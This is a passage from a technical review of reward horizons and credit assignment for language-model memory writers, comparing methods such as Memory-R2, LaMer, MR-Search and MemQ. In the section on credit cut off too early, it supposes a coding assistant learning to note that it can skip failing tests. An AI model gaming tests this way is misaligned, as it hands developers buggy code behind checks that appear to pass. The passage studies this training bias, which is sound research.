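The untrained model scored 30.6 with the same answering model, so most of the improvement occurs without the local reruns. The reruns add about 3 points, well above the standard deviation of 0.6 across repeated runs of the full method. The writer trained without the curriculum did worse than the untrained model.

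The later stages helped most on questions that combine several pieces of evidence or depend on dates. On other questions, accuracy stayed about the same as the training conversations got longer. With a 7-billion-parameter model in every role, Memory-R2 reached an F1 of 50.60, compared with 43.14 for Memory-R1.

Accuracy as judged by a language model is harder to compare across papers than F1, which doesn't depend on a judge's prompt. Yan and colleagues report 87.10% for the full method, but the released model scored 77.87% when Xia and colleagues tested it with a different judge prompt.

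All training for memory writing used just two conversations, with 328 questions in total, and a third was used to choose the checkpoints. F1 also rose from 27.88 to 50.60 on a version of LongMemEval, a separate benchmark, so the writer didn't just memorise the training conversations. But two conversations are weak evidence for general claims about which training lengths are stable. A larger and more varied set might have made the direct run less fragile.

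The figure of 24.12 also exaggerates what the curriculum contributes, because it is close to the direct run's score after it collapsed, not to its peak of 0.47 on the validation conversation. A developer who had stopped training at that peak would probably have lost a few points of F1 instead of 25. The comparison is good evidence that training directly on 32 sessions is unstable, but weaker evidence that it can't produce a decent writer.

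### Why the direct run collapsed

Yan and colleagues blame early mistakes that spread from session to session. A longer conversation gives the writer more chances to ruin an early note. Suppose that in each later session an untrained writer has a 5% chance of ruining any given entry. A note from session 1 then survives to the end of an 8-session conversation 70% of the time, but to the end of a 32-session conversation only 20% of the time. A good note therefore usually earns its reward with 8 sessions but usually earns nothing with 32, which makes the score a poor measure of the note's quality. If the shorter training stages cut the risk to 1% per session, a note survives all 31 later sessions 73% of the time, so the 32-session stage begins with a signal about as clear as the one the 8-session stage had at the start.

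The scoring formulas may have made the collapse worse. Once a store exceeds its size limit, the writer can raise a session's score by deleting facts from other sessions. This would fit the way the store swelled and shrank. Yan and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and training with the curriculum used the same formulas and didn't collapse.

Long tasks that don't involve a memory store pose a similar problem. In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) linked school maths problems into chains, with each answer feeding into the next problem, and rewarded a model only for the final answer. Training only on chains of five problems brought no improvement on long chains. A curriculum that worked up from one problem to five raised accuracy on five-problem chains from 3.57% to 9.82%. They explain that a weak model almost never completes a long chain, so it has almost no rewards to learn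 from. In their theoretical analysis, the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with chain length if training starts at full length, but only polynomially with a curriculum.

This explanation only partly fits Memory-R2, where each session has its own questions and an attempt can earn reward for some sessions while failing others. Its problem is more that rewards depend on too many later events than that they are scarce. The remedy is the same, though, and is becoming common. *Long-MDR* (2026) describes research agents that start with a low limit on tool calls and work up to 75 turns, because long attempts early in training mostly prolong searches that have already gone wrong.

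An outsider can therefore infer little from a short training window about how far ahead the developer wants the writer to look. Yan and colleagues trained on 8 sessions as a step toward 32, and they extended the longest span from 7 sessions to 31 without changing the reward formula. A developer who stops at 8 may not have got the longer version to work yet, in which case the short horizon will last only until someone solves the technical problem.

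The curriculum may not be necessary. Xia and colleagues trained on the same split of LoCoMo, scored the store only at the end of the dialogue, and describe no gradual increase in the number of sessions. Average accuracy during training rose from 75.76% over the first 20 steps to 81.41% over the last 20. Their writer had already learned from a stronger model's demonstrations and could search the store before each change, so it probably made fewer of the early mistakes that ruin a long run. They also compare attempts whose stores have come to differ, which Yan and colleagues call unfair, and treat the differences as an ordinary part of each attempt.

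Even if long windows become easy to train on, developers may stop lengthening them once longer ones no longer improve results. In *Elastic Horizon*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) trained agents with different limits on the number of steps per task. Success rates rose with the limit, then levelled off at a point that depended on the task, while training kept taking more compute. The researchers therefore set the limit automatically from the length of the agent's successful attempts, so it can shrink as well as grow. For a memory writer, the equivalent point would depend on how long its notes stay useful, and notes about a user's preferences can stay useful for years.

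## Discounting reward across repeated attempts: LaMer

A writer that takes notes on a finished conversation loses nothing by writing good ones, but an agent with its own task may have to choose between doing well now and learning something that will help later. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang et al., 2025) trains language models to make this choice. Its method, LaMer, gives the model up to three attempts at a task and has it write a reflection after a failed attempt. A discount factor sets how much a later success adds to the reward for what the model did earlier.

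### How a later success pays for an earlier attempt

Every attempt starts from the same state, so in MineSweeper the mines stay where they were. The model's parameters don't change between attempts either, so it can only do better by using its memory, which by default holds the transcripts of earlier attempts and the reflections. In working out the planning horizon, each attempt counts as a session and this memory as the memory store. The series ends at the first success or after the third attempt.

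Let r(n, t) be the reward at step t of attempt n, with steps numbered from 0, and let d be the discount for each step of delay within an attempt. From step t onward, the attempt earns

g(n, t) = r(n, t) + d·r(n, t+1) + d²·r(n, t+2) + …

The credit for the action at step t then adds the later attempts, with a second discount γ for each further attempt:

G(n, t) = g(n, t) + γ·g(n+1, 0) + γ²·g(n+2, 0) + …

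Jiang and colleagues set γ, the cross-session discount, to 0.6 by default. An action in the first of the three attempts therefore gets credit for the rewards from all three, weighted by 1, 0.6 and 0.36. An action in the second gets credit for the second and third rewards, weighted by 1 and 0.6, and an action in the third gets credit only for that attempt's reward.

A success has a reward of 10 and a failure has a reward of 0. The series stops at the first success, so at most one attempt is rewarded. If we ignore the small discount within attempts, each action in the first attempt has a return of 10 if that attempt succeeds, 6 if the second does, 3.6 if the third does, and 0 if all three fail. The model never gains by giving up a certain success, because a later success is worth at most 6. But it can gain by taking a risk in the first attempt that makes the second much more likely to succeed.

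### Which attempts reward the reflection

After a failure, the model receives a prompt to find its mistakes and write a short, improved plan. The plan goes into memory, and training adjusts the model according to the reward that follows, so the reflection is a trained memory write.

Jiang and colleagues describe that reward as coming from the next attempt in their main text, but from the subsequent attempts in their appendix. The two descriptions differ only for the reflection after the first attempt, because only one attempt remains after the second. For that reflection, the planning horizon is one session under the main text's description and two under the appendix's.

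Suppose a success earns a reward of 10, and the model can write one of two plans after failing its first attempt. The direct plan has a 40% chance of success on the second attempt and, if that fails, a 10% chance on the third. The cautious plan, which tests a doubtful square first, has a 30% chance on the second attempt, but if that fails, the model has learned enough for a 50% chance on the third. If only the second attempt counts, the direct plan earns 4 on average and the cautious plan earns 3. If the third attempt also counts, with its reward multiplied by a discount factor of 0.6, the direct plan earns 4.36 and the cautious plan earns 5.1, so training would teach the model to write cautious plans.

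"Reward" might also mean the next attempt's full credit G, which already contains the discounted reward of the attempt after it. In that case, both descriptions would give a horizon of two sessions. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2026), in the anonymous version under review at the ICLR conference, contains only the appendix's description. The sentence about the next attempt was added later and could be either a correction or a loose summary. Checking the released code would resolve this.

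The same version prints a trained agent's reflections, which are not very good. On its first attempt at a MineSweeper board, the agent opened the third cell of the bottom row and hit a mine. Its first reflection recorded this correctly, but its second, written after the second attempt also failed, recommended opening the same cell. The reward depends only on whether a later attempt succeeds, so a false statement in a reflection can lower the reward only if the agent acts on it. Here the agent still had the first reflection in memory and could have ignored the bad advice.

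### Better by the third attempt, often worse in the first

Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters. For each task, LaMer ran eight series of up to three attempts, while ordinary reinforcement learning ran 24 independent attempts, so neither method had more than 24 attempts to learn from. LaMer still took about twice as long to train because the attempts in a series have to run one after another.

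The strongest ordinary method was GiGPO, a relative of GRPO that compares individual steps as well as whole attempts. The environments were Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets; MineSweeper; and Webshop, a simulated shop where the agent must buy a product that fits a description. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved within one, two and three attempts.

| | Attempts | GiGPO | LaMer |
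|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 1 | 41.6 | 42.4 |
| | 2 | 43.6 | 52.0 |
| | 3 | 44.1 | 55.9 |
| MineSweeper | 1 | 52.0 | 44.1 |
| | 2 | 54.9 | 66.4 |
| | 3 | 55.1 | 74.4 |
| Webshop | 1 | 73.4 | 67.8 |
| | 2 | 74.6 | 84.4 |
| | 3 | 75.2 | 89.1 |

LaMer's first attempts were worse than GiGPO's on MineSweeper and Webshop, as one would expect from a model that has learned to give up some early reward for later reward. Under LaMer's own formula, with a success on the second attempt counting for 0.6 and one on the third for 0.36, it earns the equivalent of 60.4 first-attempt successes per 100 MineSweeper boards, compared with 53.8 for GiGPO. On these figures, LaMer scores higher than GiGPO at any discount factor above about 0.36 on MineSweeper and about 0.33 on Webshop.

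A user who allows only one attempt would still do better with GiGPO on those two tasks. On a real shopping site, a failed attempt could also mean paying for the wrong item.

LaMer's weaker first attempts may not be entirely a trade-off for better later ones. Its model had only eight first attempts per task to learn from, compared with GiGPO's 24, so it had less practice at starting without notes. The first-attempt disadvantage also disappeared when Jiang and colleagues repeated the MineSweeper experiment with Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. In that experiment, LaMer led 47.7% to 39.1% on the first attempt and 65.6% to 42.2% within three attempts.

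Jiang and colleagues found some direct evidence of exploration. When they sampled many attempts at the same task, the model trained with LaMer varied its actions more than the models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. The untrained model varied them even more but solved few tasks, so variety is useful only if the model can learn from the results.

LaMer's lead could also come from having a memory, which GiGPO lacked. Jiang and colleagues tested this by giving the GiGPO-trained model the same transcripts and reflections at test time. Its success within three attempts rose to 47.9% on Sokoban and 60.4% on MineSweeper, but fell to 74.0% on Webshop. Access to the memory therefore explains about a third of LaMer's lead on Sokoban, about a quarter on MineSweeper and none on Webshop, and the rest comes from training across attempts.

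LaMer's advantage also carried over to new kinds of task. In ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, the researchers trained on four kinds of task and tested on two others. LaMer solved 81.0% of the tasks that involved cooling an object, compared with 58.1% for ordinary reinforcement learning, and 50.2% of the tasks that involved moving two objects, compared with 36.0%.

### Choosing the discount

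Jiang and colleagues also trained models with discount factors of 0.3, 0.45, 0.6, 0.75 and 0.9. Success within three attempts was highest at about 0.6 on Sokoban and Webshop, and at about 0.9 on MineSweeper. They conclude that MineSweeper benefits more from exploring early.

One reason might be that a failed attempt at MineSweeper reveals where a mine is, and the mine will be in the same place on the next attempt. In Sokoban the whole board is visible from the start, so a failure reveals only that one plan was bad. But this doesn't explain why the best discount was still 0.6 in Webshop, where the agent also has to search for hidden information.

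It is odd that discounting improves success within three attempts. This measure counts a success the same whichever attempt achieves it, so the matching discount factor is 1, meaning no discount. If training were perfect, lowering the factor could only hurt. A factor of 0.6 probably works better because later rewards are noisier. If so, the best factor depends partly on how many attempts the trainer can average over, and a developer with more computing power might choose a longer horizon for the same task.

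The experiments didn't include a discount of 0, which would show how the model behaves when later attempts don't count at all.

### Transcripts or reflections

By default, LaMer's model can read both its old transcripts and its reflections. Jiang and colleagues also trained versions with only one of these, and measured success within three attempts:

| Memory contents | Sokoban | MineSweeper | Webshop |
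|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts only | 34.8 | 69.5 | 89.3 |
| Reflections only | 56.4 | 80.5 | 92.8 |
| Both | 55.9 | 74.4 | 89.1 |

Reflections alone did best on every task, although the difference on Sokoban is tiny. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a short note gives more focused guidance. This version is also the closest to a real memory store, because the model keeps only what it wrote down.

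With transcripts alone, LaMer did worse on Sokoban than GiGPO, which had no memory and scored 44.1%. So rewarding the first attempt for later successes isn't enough if the model can't make good use of what happened in that attempt. But on Webshop, LaMer with transcripts alone easily beat GiGPO. None of these versions separates the effect of having reflections from the effect of training the model to write them. That would require a model that writes reflections but gets no reward for them.

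### Credit for the mistake itself

LaMer's formula can also reward errors. Suppose of eight series on one MineSweeper board, two succeed in the first attempt, two succeed in the second, and four never succeed. Their first attempts earn 10, 6 and 0, for an average of 4. The first attempts that hit a mine but led to a success in the second attempt are 2 points above average, so training makes all their moves more probable, including the move that hit the mine.

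*Agent Reinforcement Learning via Pivotal-Aware Self-Feedback Retry* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection and proposes a fix called PivoARL. The model's reflection must name the turn where the attempt first went wrong, and the next attempt restarts from that turn. Moves before the mistake get credit from later attempts, as in LaMer, while the mistake and everything after it get credit only from their own attempt. The reflection gets only the reward of the next attempt, so its planning horizon is one session.

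PivoARL solved 78.1% of MineSweeper boards within three attempts. When Guo and colleagues let mistakes receive credit for later rewards again, it solved only 54.6%. Withholding that credit matters more in PivoARL than in LaMer, because PivoARL's retry starts at the mistake, so its success is no evidence that the mistake helped. In LaMer, where the whole attempt starts again, the model can at least learn where a mine is by hitting it.

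Guo and colleagues also ran LaMer themselves, again with Qwen3-4B. It beat GiGPO on MineSweeper (61.5% to 48.4%) and on a set of simulated science tasks, but lost on Webshop (75.2% to 82.6%) and ALFWorld. Researchers have little reason to tune a rival method carefully, so this isn't a decisive failure to replicate. But GiGPO was also a rival method, and it did better on Webshop in their runs than in the original study. The benefit of training across attempts looks solid on MineSweeper but doubtful on Webshop.

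### Three attempts at one task

Unlike an ordinary memory store, LaMer's setting keeps the horizon short. It allows only three attempts, so a reward can reach back at most two attempts. Even with more attempts, the discount would limit the horizon, because at 0.6 a success nine attempts later would count for only about 1% of its full value.

Because the attempts stop at the first success, a reflection can help earn only one reward. LaMer could therefore never reward a note like B in the earlier example for being useful in six sessions. Even if the attempts continued, a discount of 0.6 would be too low for B to beat A.

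Every attempt is also at the same task, so a reflection such as "the mine is in the third cell" is as useful as a general lesson about how to play. It would be useless or harmful on a different board. The success on new household chores comes from habits that training built into the model's parameters, not from notes about earlier chores. Because the task resets each time, the model can make the next attempt easier only by learning about the task.

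How long the benefit of reflecting lasts is also unclear. *VRL-Bench* (2026) tested agents with different chances of seeing their stored reflections before each new attempt. It reports that an early advantage from reflection may not persist over more attempts, and that showing the reflections every time did not always give the highest success rate. An agent that keeps following its own diagnosis may miss solutions it would have found by starting afresh. In ALFWorld, agents that saw their reflections three-quarters of the time had an average success rate across all attempts 7.1 percentage points higher than agents that never saw them.

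### Withholding reward from early attempts: MR-Search

*Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to answering questions with a search engine. In its method, MR-Search, the model searches, gives an answer, reflects on it, and then searches and answers again. The model is never shown whether an answer was right, so the series can't stop at the first success. Each answer earns a reward of 1 if it exactly matches a reference answer and 0 otherwise.

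The algorithm runs five series of attempts per question. It takes each answer's reward and subtracts the average reward of the other series at the same attempt. The credit for an attempt is the discounted sum of these differences from that attempt onward. With the default discount of 1, the last answer counts as much towards the first attempt's credit as the first answer does.

MR-Search can also withhold the reward from chosen attempts, which Xiao and colleagues call exploration attempts. In their test, these were the first two of four. The model still has the results in its context, but whether those two answers were right doesn't affect training, so the first attempt gets credit only from the third and fourth.

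Suppose a series goes wrong, wrong, right, right, while the other series are right half the time at every attempt. The credit for each attempt is then:

| Attempt | Answer | Discount of 0 | Discount of 1 | Discount of 1, first two rewards withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wrong | −0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| 2 | wrong | −0.5 | +0.5 | +1 |
| 3 | right | +0.5 | +1 | +1 |
| 4 | right | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |

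With a discount of 0, training discourages the first attempt because it was wrong. When the early rewards are withheld, training strongly encourages the same attempt because of the rewards that followed it. Unlike truncating credit, which removes the most distant rewards, withholding removes the nearest ones. The horizon still ends at the fourth attempt, but training no longer rewards correct early answers in themselves. *MAGE* (2026) goes further and trains on the final attempt's reward.

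Xiao and colleagues compared MR-Search with Search-R1, which trains on single attempts. Across seven question sets, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 46.0% with MR-Search and 42.1% with Search-R1, while a 3-billion-parameter model averaged 41.4% and 34.7%. Letting the model trained with Search-R1 reflect and try again at test time helped only marginally, as did giving GiGPO a memory.

The MR-Search experiments also include the test missing from the LaMer experiments. With a discount of 0, the 7-billion-parameter model's average fell from 46.0% to 43.8%, compared with 43.5% for Search-R1 (slightly higher than in the main results). MR-Search therefore lost almost all of its advantage over Search-R1 when later answers no longer counted towards earlier attempts, even though the model still practised reflecting and trying again.

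Withholding the early rewards raised accuracy from 41.3% to 43.2% on ASearcher, a set of harder questions that need long searches, but lowered it by 0.3 to 4.2 points on all seven other sets. The gain on ASearcher is about 27 questions out of 1,400, so some of it may be luck. The largest loss is less likely to be luck, because it was on a set with more than 7,000 questions. If a model can often answer a question on its first attempt, withholding the reward for that answer leaves the model with less to learn from.

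## Two mathematical examples of credit cut off too early

A short horizon can make training overlook useful notes, but it can also train a writer to produce harmful ones. Suppose a coding assistant writes a note that it can get past a failing test by skipping it. This saves time in the next session, for a reward of 2. The note stays in the store, and in each of the following five sessions the assistant skips a test that would have caught a bug, for a reward of −1 each time. The note's true value is 2 − 5 = −3, so writing nothing would have been better. With a one-session window, the note's value is +2, so training encourages the assistant to write it.

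Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, a one-session window can push the writer towards this note just as hard as a six-session window pushes it away. Running more attempts doesn't help, because averaging removes noise but not bias, an error in the same direction every time.

The standard examples of this problem come from two papers, from 2017 and 2018. Both examples are simple enough to solve with algebra, though neither involves language models that write notes.

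### A parameter that helps first and harms later

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps a state, which is a fixed-length list of numbers that it updates at every step:

stateₜ₊₁ = F(inputₜ₊₁, stateₜ, θ)

Here θ stands for the network's parameters. The state holds everything the network retains from earlier steps, so it works as a memory, and each update is a kind of write.

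The usual way to train such a network is backpropagation through time. It calculates the gradient, meaning how much the total loss (the error that training tries to reduce) would change if θ rose slightly. Let δₜ be the effect of the state at step t on all losses from step t onward. Working backwards from the end of the sequence,

δₜ = (direct effect on the loss at step t) + δₜ₊₁ · (effect of stateₜ on stateₜ₊₁)

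The second term carries credit from later losses back to earlier updates. Truncated backpropagation splits the sequence into blocks of L steps and drops that term at the end of each block. The network still carries its state into the next block, so an old update can keep causing errors there, but training no longer uses those errors to correct it. Hy-Memory's windows work the same way.

Tallec and Ollivier (2017), in *Unbiasing Truncated Backpropagation Through Time*, tested this on a task they call influence balancing. Each of 23 agents in a row holds one number. At every step, an agent's new number is half its old one plus half its right-hand neighbour's, plus a signal, which is θ for the ten agents on the left and −θ for the 13 on the right. Training adjusts θ to bring the leftmost agent's number to 1. They compare this to choosing the daily dose of a drug whose effects arrive after different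 delays.

Once the row settles, each of the ten positive agents contributes 2θ to the leftmost agent's number and each of the 13 negative agents contributes −2θ, so the number is 2 · (10 − 13) · θ = −6θ, and the correct answer is θ = −1/6. But the positive signals arrive first. In a block of ten steps, none of the negative signals has time to reach the leftmost agent, so raising θ seems to raise its number. If θ starts at zero, training raises θ, and the number eventually falls. The error then grows, which makes the next step in the wrong direction larger. A lower learning rate only slows this down.

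The equations give the average effect of θ that the algorithm measures in a settled row, which can be set beside the results of the three runs:

| Block length | Measured effect of θ | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | +5.5 | diverged |
| 100 steps | +0.6 | diverged |
| 200 steps | −2.7 | converged |
| No truncation | −6 | not run |

For a row of 23 agents, 100 steps are too few because a loss near the start of a block can be traced back only a few steps, however long the block is, and these early losses reflect only the positive signals. The sign becomes correct at about 110 steps.

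The same thing can happen with the note about skipping tests. If every note gets its own window, four sessions are enough to make its value negative. But if the trainer uses streams of fixed length and the writer adds such a note in every session, the credit for notes near the end of a stream includes their early gain but leaves out most of the later loss. The average credit is exactly zero in a six-session stream and becomes negative only at seven sessions or more.

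Tallec and Ollivier's solution is to cut the sequence at random points. When a step with cut probability c is not cut, the algorithm multiplies the credit passing back through it by 1/(1 − c). On average this restores the full gradient. With blocks averaging 16 steps, all five of their runs converged.

The drawback of this method is noise. A trainer could do something similar for memory by always counting the next session, following only one note in ten for the other five sessions, and multiplying those later results by ten. The note about skipping tests would then score +2 nine times out of ten and −48 the tenth time. The average is the correct −3, but a trainer with only eight attempts would often see only +2.

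Truncation doesn't always do this much damage. In *Unbiased Online Recurrent Optimization* (2017), which introduced influence balancing, Tallec and Ollivier also trained networks to predict text in which a run of up to 32 a's is followed by the same number of b's. With credit cut off after 16 steps, one common type of network, the LSTM, reached a loss of 0.144 bits per character, close to the theoretical minimum of 0.14, while another, the GRU, got stuck at 0.207. A short cut-off is dangerous when early and late effects conflict, and the designer may not know in advance whether they do.

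### A learning rate judged too soon

The second example concerns an outer loop, which tunes a learner by checking how well it does after some training. *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2018) studied outer loops that choose a learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Every check requires a training run, so researchers typically judged a learning rate after a hundred steps or so and then used it for many thousands.

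Their model of training is a ball in a bowl with noisy pushes. In one direction, let h be the curvature of the bowl, A the average squared distance from the bottom, and σ² the variance of the noise. A step with learning rate α changes A to

A′ = (1 − αh)²·A + (αhσ)²

The first term is progress towards the bottom and the second is jitter from noise. A′ is smallest when α = A / (h(A + σ²)), which gives A′ = Aσ² / (A + σ²). With only one direction, a smaller A now always allows a smaller A later, so the greedy choice (the best one for the next step) is also best in the long run.

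The trouble starts when several directions with different curvatures share one learning rate. The loss is then ½ΣhᵢAᵢ plus a constant, and the greedy learning rate is

α = Σhᵢ²Aᵢ / Σhᵢ³(Aᵢ + σᵢ²)

Steep directions dominate this formula because of the powers of h. The ball soon gets near the bottom in those directions, and from then on the quickest way to reduce the loss is to damp the jitter by lowering α. But a low α also stops progress in the gentle directions, where most of the remaining loss is.

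For example, suppose a steep direction has h = 1 and σ² = 1, and a gentle one has h = 0.01 and no noise. A starts at 1 in the steep direction and 200 in the gentle one, so they contribute 0.5 and 1 to the loss. The greedy learning rate starts at 0.51, then drops to 0.35, 0.26, and 0.22, reaching about 0.1 by the eleventh step. After 250 steps the loss is still about 0.8. If the outer loop holds the rate at 0.5 for 240 steps and uses the greedy rate only for the last ten, the loss falls to about 0.13.

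Wu and colleagues ran a version with 1,000 directions for 250 steps, also tuning momentum, which carries over part of the previous step. The greedy schedule ended with a loss of 63.86, compared with 4.25 for a schedule optimised for the final step. Even the best fixed settings beat the greedy schedule, with a loss of 42.19. When they removed the noise, the greedy schedule matched the optimised one. So the bias needs both noise and uneven curvature, which are usually present when training a neural network.

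They then tuned the learning-rate schedule of a small network that classifies handwritten digits, using horizons of 100, 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 steps. Shorter horizons gave better results at first but worse results later. After 20,000 steps, the training loss with the 100-step schedule was more than a thousand times the loss with the 20,000-step schedule, although the classification errors differed less.

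In memory terms, this is the choice between notes A and B from the earlier example. Choosing A over B gains 2 in the next session and loses 1 in each of the following five, like the note about skipping tests. Suppose the writer adds one note per session and the store keeps them all. Writing A every time earns 3 per session. Writing B every time earns 1 in the first session, 2 in the second, and so on up to a steady 6. The totals are equal after five sessions, so anyone who compares the two policies before then will prefer A.

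The two papers also cover two different ways of shortening a horizon. Tallec and Ollivier studied truncated credit, whereas Wu and colleagues calculated their gradients exactly, so the bias they found came entirely from a short evaluation window. A better algorithm can fix truncated credit, but it makes the bias from a short window worse because it optimises the wrong objective more thoroughly.

### Why designers cut credit short anyway

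One reason to cut credit off early is to save computer memory. Full backpropagation stores every intermediate state, so its memory use grows with the length of the sequence. *Less is More* (2025) describes a reasoning network that greatly reduces memory use by tracking gradients for only the last two of six steps.

Another is waiting time. *Celo2* (2026) trains a small network to act as an optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates). It improves that network after every short segment of a training run instead of waiting for the run to end. For a memory writer in live use, six sessions might take several weeks.

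The third reason is variance. According to *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers*, gradients are strongly biased when the cut-off is short and can become enormous when it is long. Rewards for notes have a milder version of this problem. Suppose unrelated events make each session's reward vary independently with a standard deviation of 5, and the trainer compares attempts with and without the note about skipping tests. The table shows how many attempts of each kind it needs before the note's average effect is twice the standard error:

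| Window | Effect of the note | Noise (standard deviation) | Attempts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 session | +2 | 5 | 50 |
| 3 sessions | 0 | 8.7 | no number is enough |
| 4 sessions | −1 | 10 | 800 |
| 6 sessions | −3 | 12.2 | 133 |

The six-session window needs 2.7 times as many attempts as the one-session window, and each attempt is six times as long, so reaching the correct answer takes 16 times as many sessions as reaching the wrong one. The intermediate windows need even more sessions. A designer who tried two or three sessions instead of one would see the signal weaken but keep the same sign, and might reasonably conclude that the shorter window was better.

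### What newer results confirm and revise

Schiller and Müller (2026) prove in *Truncated backpropagation through time induces a two-sided gradient turnpike property* that if a state's influence on later states fades exponentially, the error from truncation also fades exponentially with distance from the edges of the block. They therefore calculate gradients over a longer stretch but update the network using only the middle, where every step has enough past and future around it. If the calculated gradient is larger than the bound on its error, it must point less than 90 degrees away from the true gradient.

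On a standard test of modelling a physical system from its inputs and outputs, 40 extra steps on each side gave 1.12 times the test error of full backpropagation and made training about 5.7 times as fast. More context didn't always help, since the error was 1.51 times that of full backpropagation with 10 extra steps but 2.25 times with 20. Schiller and Müller attribute this to the randomness of a limited training run, because their theorem covers the accuracy of the gradient, not the result of training.

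Influence also fades exponentially in the influence-balancing task, so fading alone doesn't make a short cut-off safe. Their arrangement would help there, because if every update had 60 later steps to be judged on, the measured effect of θ would be about −5.9, close to the true −6. A trainer of memory writers could copy this by learning only from notes that are followed by enough sessions, and using the last few sessions of each stream only to score earlier notes. It is harder to say how many sessions are enough, because a line of text in a memory store doesn't fade and can mislead the fiftieth session as easily as the second.

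In *Streaming Recurrent Memory*, Elsayed, Pham and Mahmood (2026) study networks that learn from each piece of data as it arrives and keep no record of it, so credit reaches back only one step. Later feedback therefore cannot reach the write that stored a fact. The paper compares the one-step gradient with the part of the gradient that truncation leaves out. The two were mostly unrelated and sometimes pointed in opposite directions for the parameters that control writing, but they rarely conflicted for those that control how fast memories decay.

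They responded by designing a network that doesn't learn to write. It stores everything in a fixed, random format and learns mainly how to read it. In a maze where the agent had to remember which way each of eight symbols pointed, it succeeded more than 99% of the time, compared with 63% for a network with a learned write. When they let training adjust the write, accuracy on a recall task fell. But such a network can't learn what to erase, so its memory gets more crowded as it stores more. A note-taking model with a one-session horizon could similarly store everything and leave the selection to the reader, with the same drawback.

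*RLHS* (2025) extends the argument to human feedback by treating a person's immediate rating of an AI system's behaviour as a truncation after zero steps. It proves that as raters see the consequences over a longer period before rating, the differences in their estimates of usefulness approach the true differences exponentially fast.

Short-horizon bias also persists in the field where Wu and colleagues found it. Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, report that the training of learned optimizers still favours short runs, despite a method, also used in *Celo2*, that removes the bias from truncation. The method randomly perturbs the optimizer's parameters in each segment of a run and credits each segment's loss to the sum of all perturbations so far in that run. But it can't account for losses after the run ends, and because every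 run starts from scratch, the optimizer gets most of its practice on the early steps.

Their remedy is to save the state when a run stops improving and start most later runs from there. On its own, this made gradients larger and noisier and destabilised training, much as Memory-R2's writer collapsed when it trained on 32 sessions from the start. Training worked once they also had the learned optimizer imitate a standard one at first, then gradually phased out the imitation. With both changes, a simple learned optimizer trained an image classifier to 75.2% accuracy, up from 32.1%. Some of that improvement comes from the imitation, which also helped without the saved states. In their language-model test, the advantage of the saved states grew later in training.

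## Passing credit back to the memories that led to a memory: MemRL and MemQ

A memory system can also learn from reward without training the language model. The system gives each stored memory a value that estimates how well tasks go when the model sees that memory. It updates these values after each task and uses them to choose which memories to show the model next time. This works even with a commercial model whose parameters the developer can't change.

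The question of horizon also arises when a memory from January helps the model produce a better one in March. MemRL gives the January memory no credit for what the March one achieves, while MemQ, a later system from an overlapping team, gives it a share.

### One value per memory

In the system that Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *MemRL*, each memory consists of a past request, a record of what the agent did about it, and a value Q. When a new task arrives, the system finds memories of similar requests and ranks them by an equal mix of similarity and value. The model attempts the task with the top few in its context and earns a reward r. Each of those memories then gets a new value:

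new Q = old Q + α·(r − old Q)

The learning rate α sets how far one result changes the value Q. If Q is 0.5 and α is 0.3, a success with a reward of 1 raises Q to 0.65. Finally, a language model summarises the attempt, and the summary is stored as a new memory.

Zhang and colleagues start from the Q-learning formula, which includes the discounted value of the best memory for the next task. They drop that term by treating every task as the final one. This is equivalent to a discount factor of zero, so a memory gets credit only for tasks in which it was in the model's context.

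MemRL still outperformed MemP, a system that turns past attempts into written procedures but doesn't learn values. After ten passes through five benchmarks, MemRL solved an average of 77.2% of the tasks, compared with 73.6% for MemP. On new tasks from three of the benchmarks, MemRL averaged 79.4% and MemP 76.6%.

The value is an average per use, so it doesn't measure how long a memory stays useful. Suppose the store contains notes A and B from the earlier example, with accurate values of 3 and 1, and the context has room for one. The system correctly picks A for the next session. A is worthless after that, but the system keeps retrieving it as its stored value falls to 2.1, 1.47, 1.03 and then 0.72. If the notes are equally similar to the task, the system switches to B only after four wasted sessions.

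### Credit along a chain of memories

*MemQ* (Liao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) adds a record of where each memory came from. When the model finishes a task, MemQ links the new memory to its parents, the memories that the model had in view. Over time these links form a family tree in which a memory can have several parents.

Suppose a task earns a reward R and produces a new memory. For each memory m that the system retrieved for the task, MemQ calculates an error:

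error = R + γ·Q(new memory) − Q(m)

The middle term is bootstrapping, because the new memory's value stands in for rewards that it hasn't earned yet. MemQ changes Q(m) by α·error and then passes the same error back along the links. An ancestor d links behind m changes by

α·(γλ)ᵈ·error

where λ is a second factor between 0 and 1. This adapts eligibility traces, a standard technique in reinforcement learning. In the usual version, each action leaves a trace that fades with every time step, and a later error updates earlier actions in proportion to what remains of their traces. In MemQ the trace fades with every link instead. A memory can therefore sit unread for six months without losing any credit, which would not be true under a cross-session discount.

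Suppose memory 1 was in view when the model produced memory 2, and memory 2 was in view when it produced memory 3. The model then completes a task with memory 3 in view, earns a reward of 1, and produces memory 4. Let α = 0.3, γ = 0.5 and λ = 0.8, and let memories 1 to 3 each have a value of 0.5. MemQ starts a new memory at the average value of its parents, so memory 4 starts at 0.5.

The error for memory 3 is 1 + 0.5·0.5 − 0.5 = 0.75, so its value rises by 0.3·0.75 = 0.225. Since γλ is 0.4, the value of memory 2 rises by 0.4 times as much (0.09), and that of memory 1 by 0.4² = 0.16 times as much (0.036).

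| | MemRL | MemQ with λ = 0 | MemQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory 3 | 0.65 | 0.725 | 0.725 |
| Memory 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.59 |
| Memory 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.536 |

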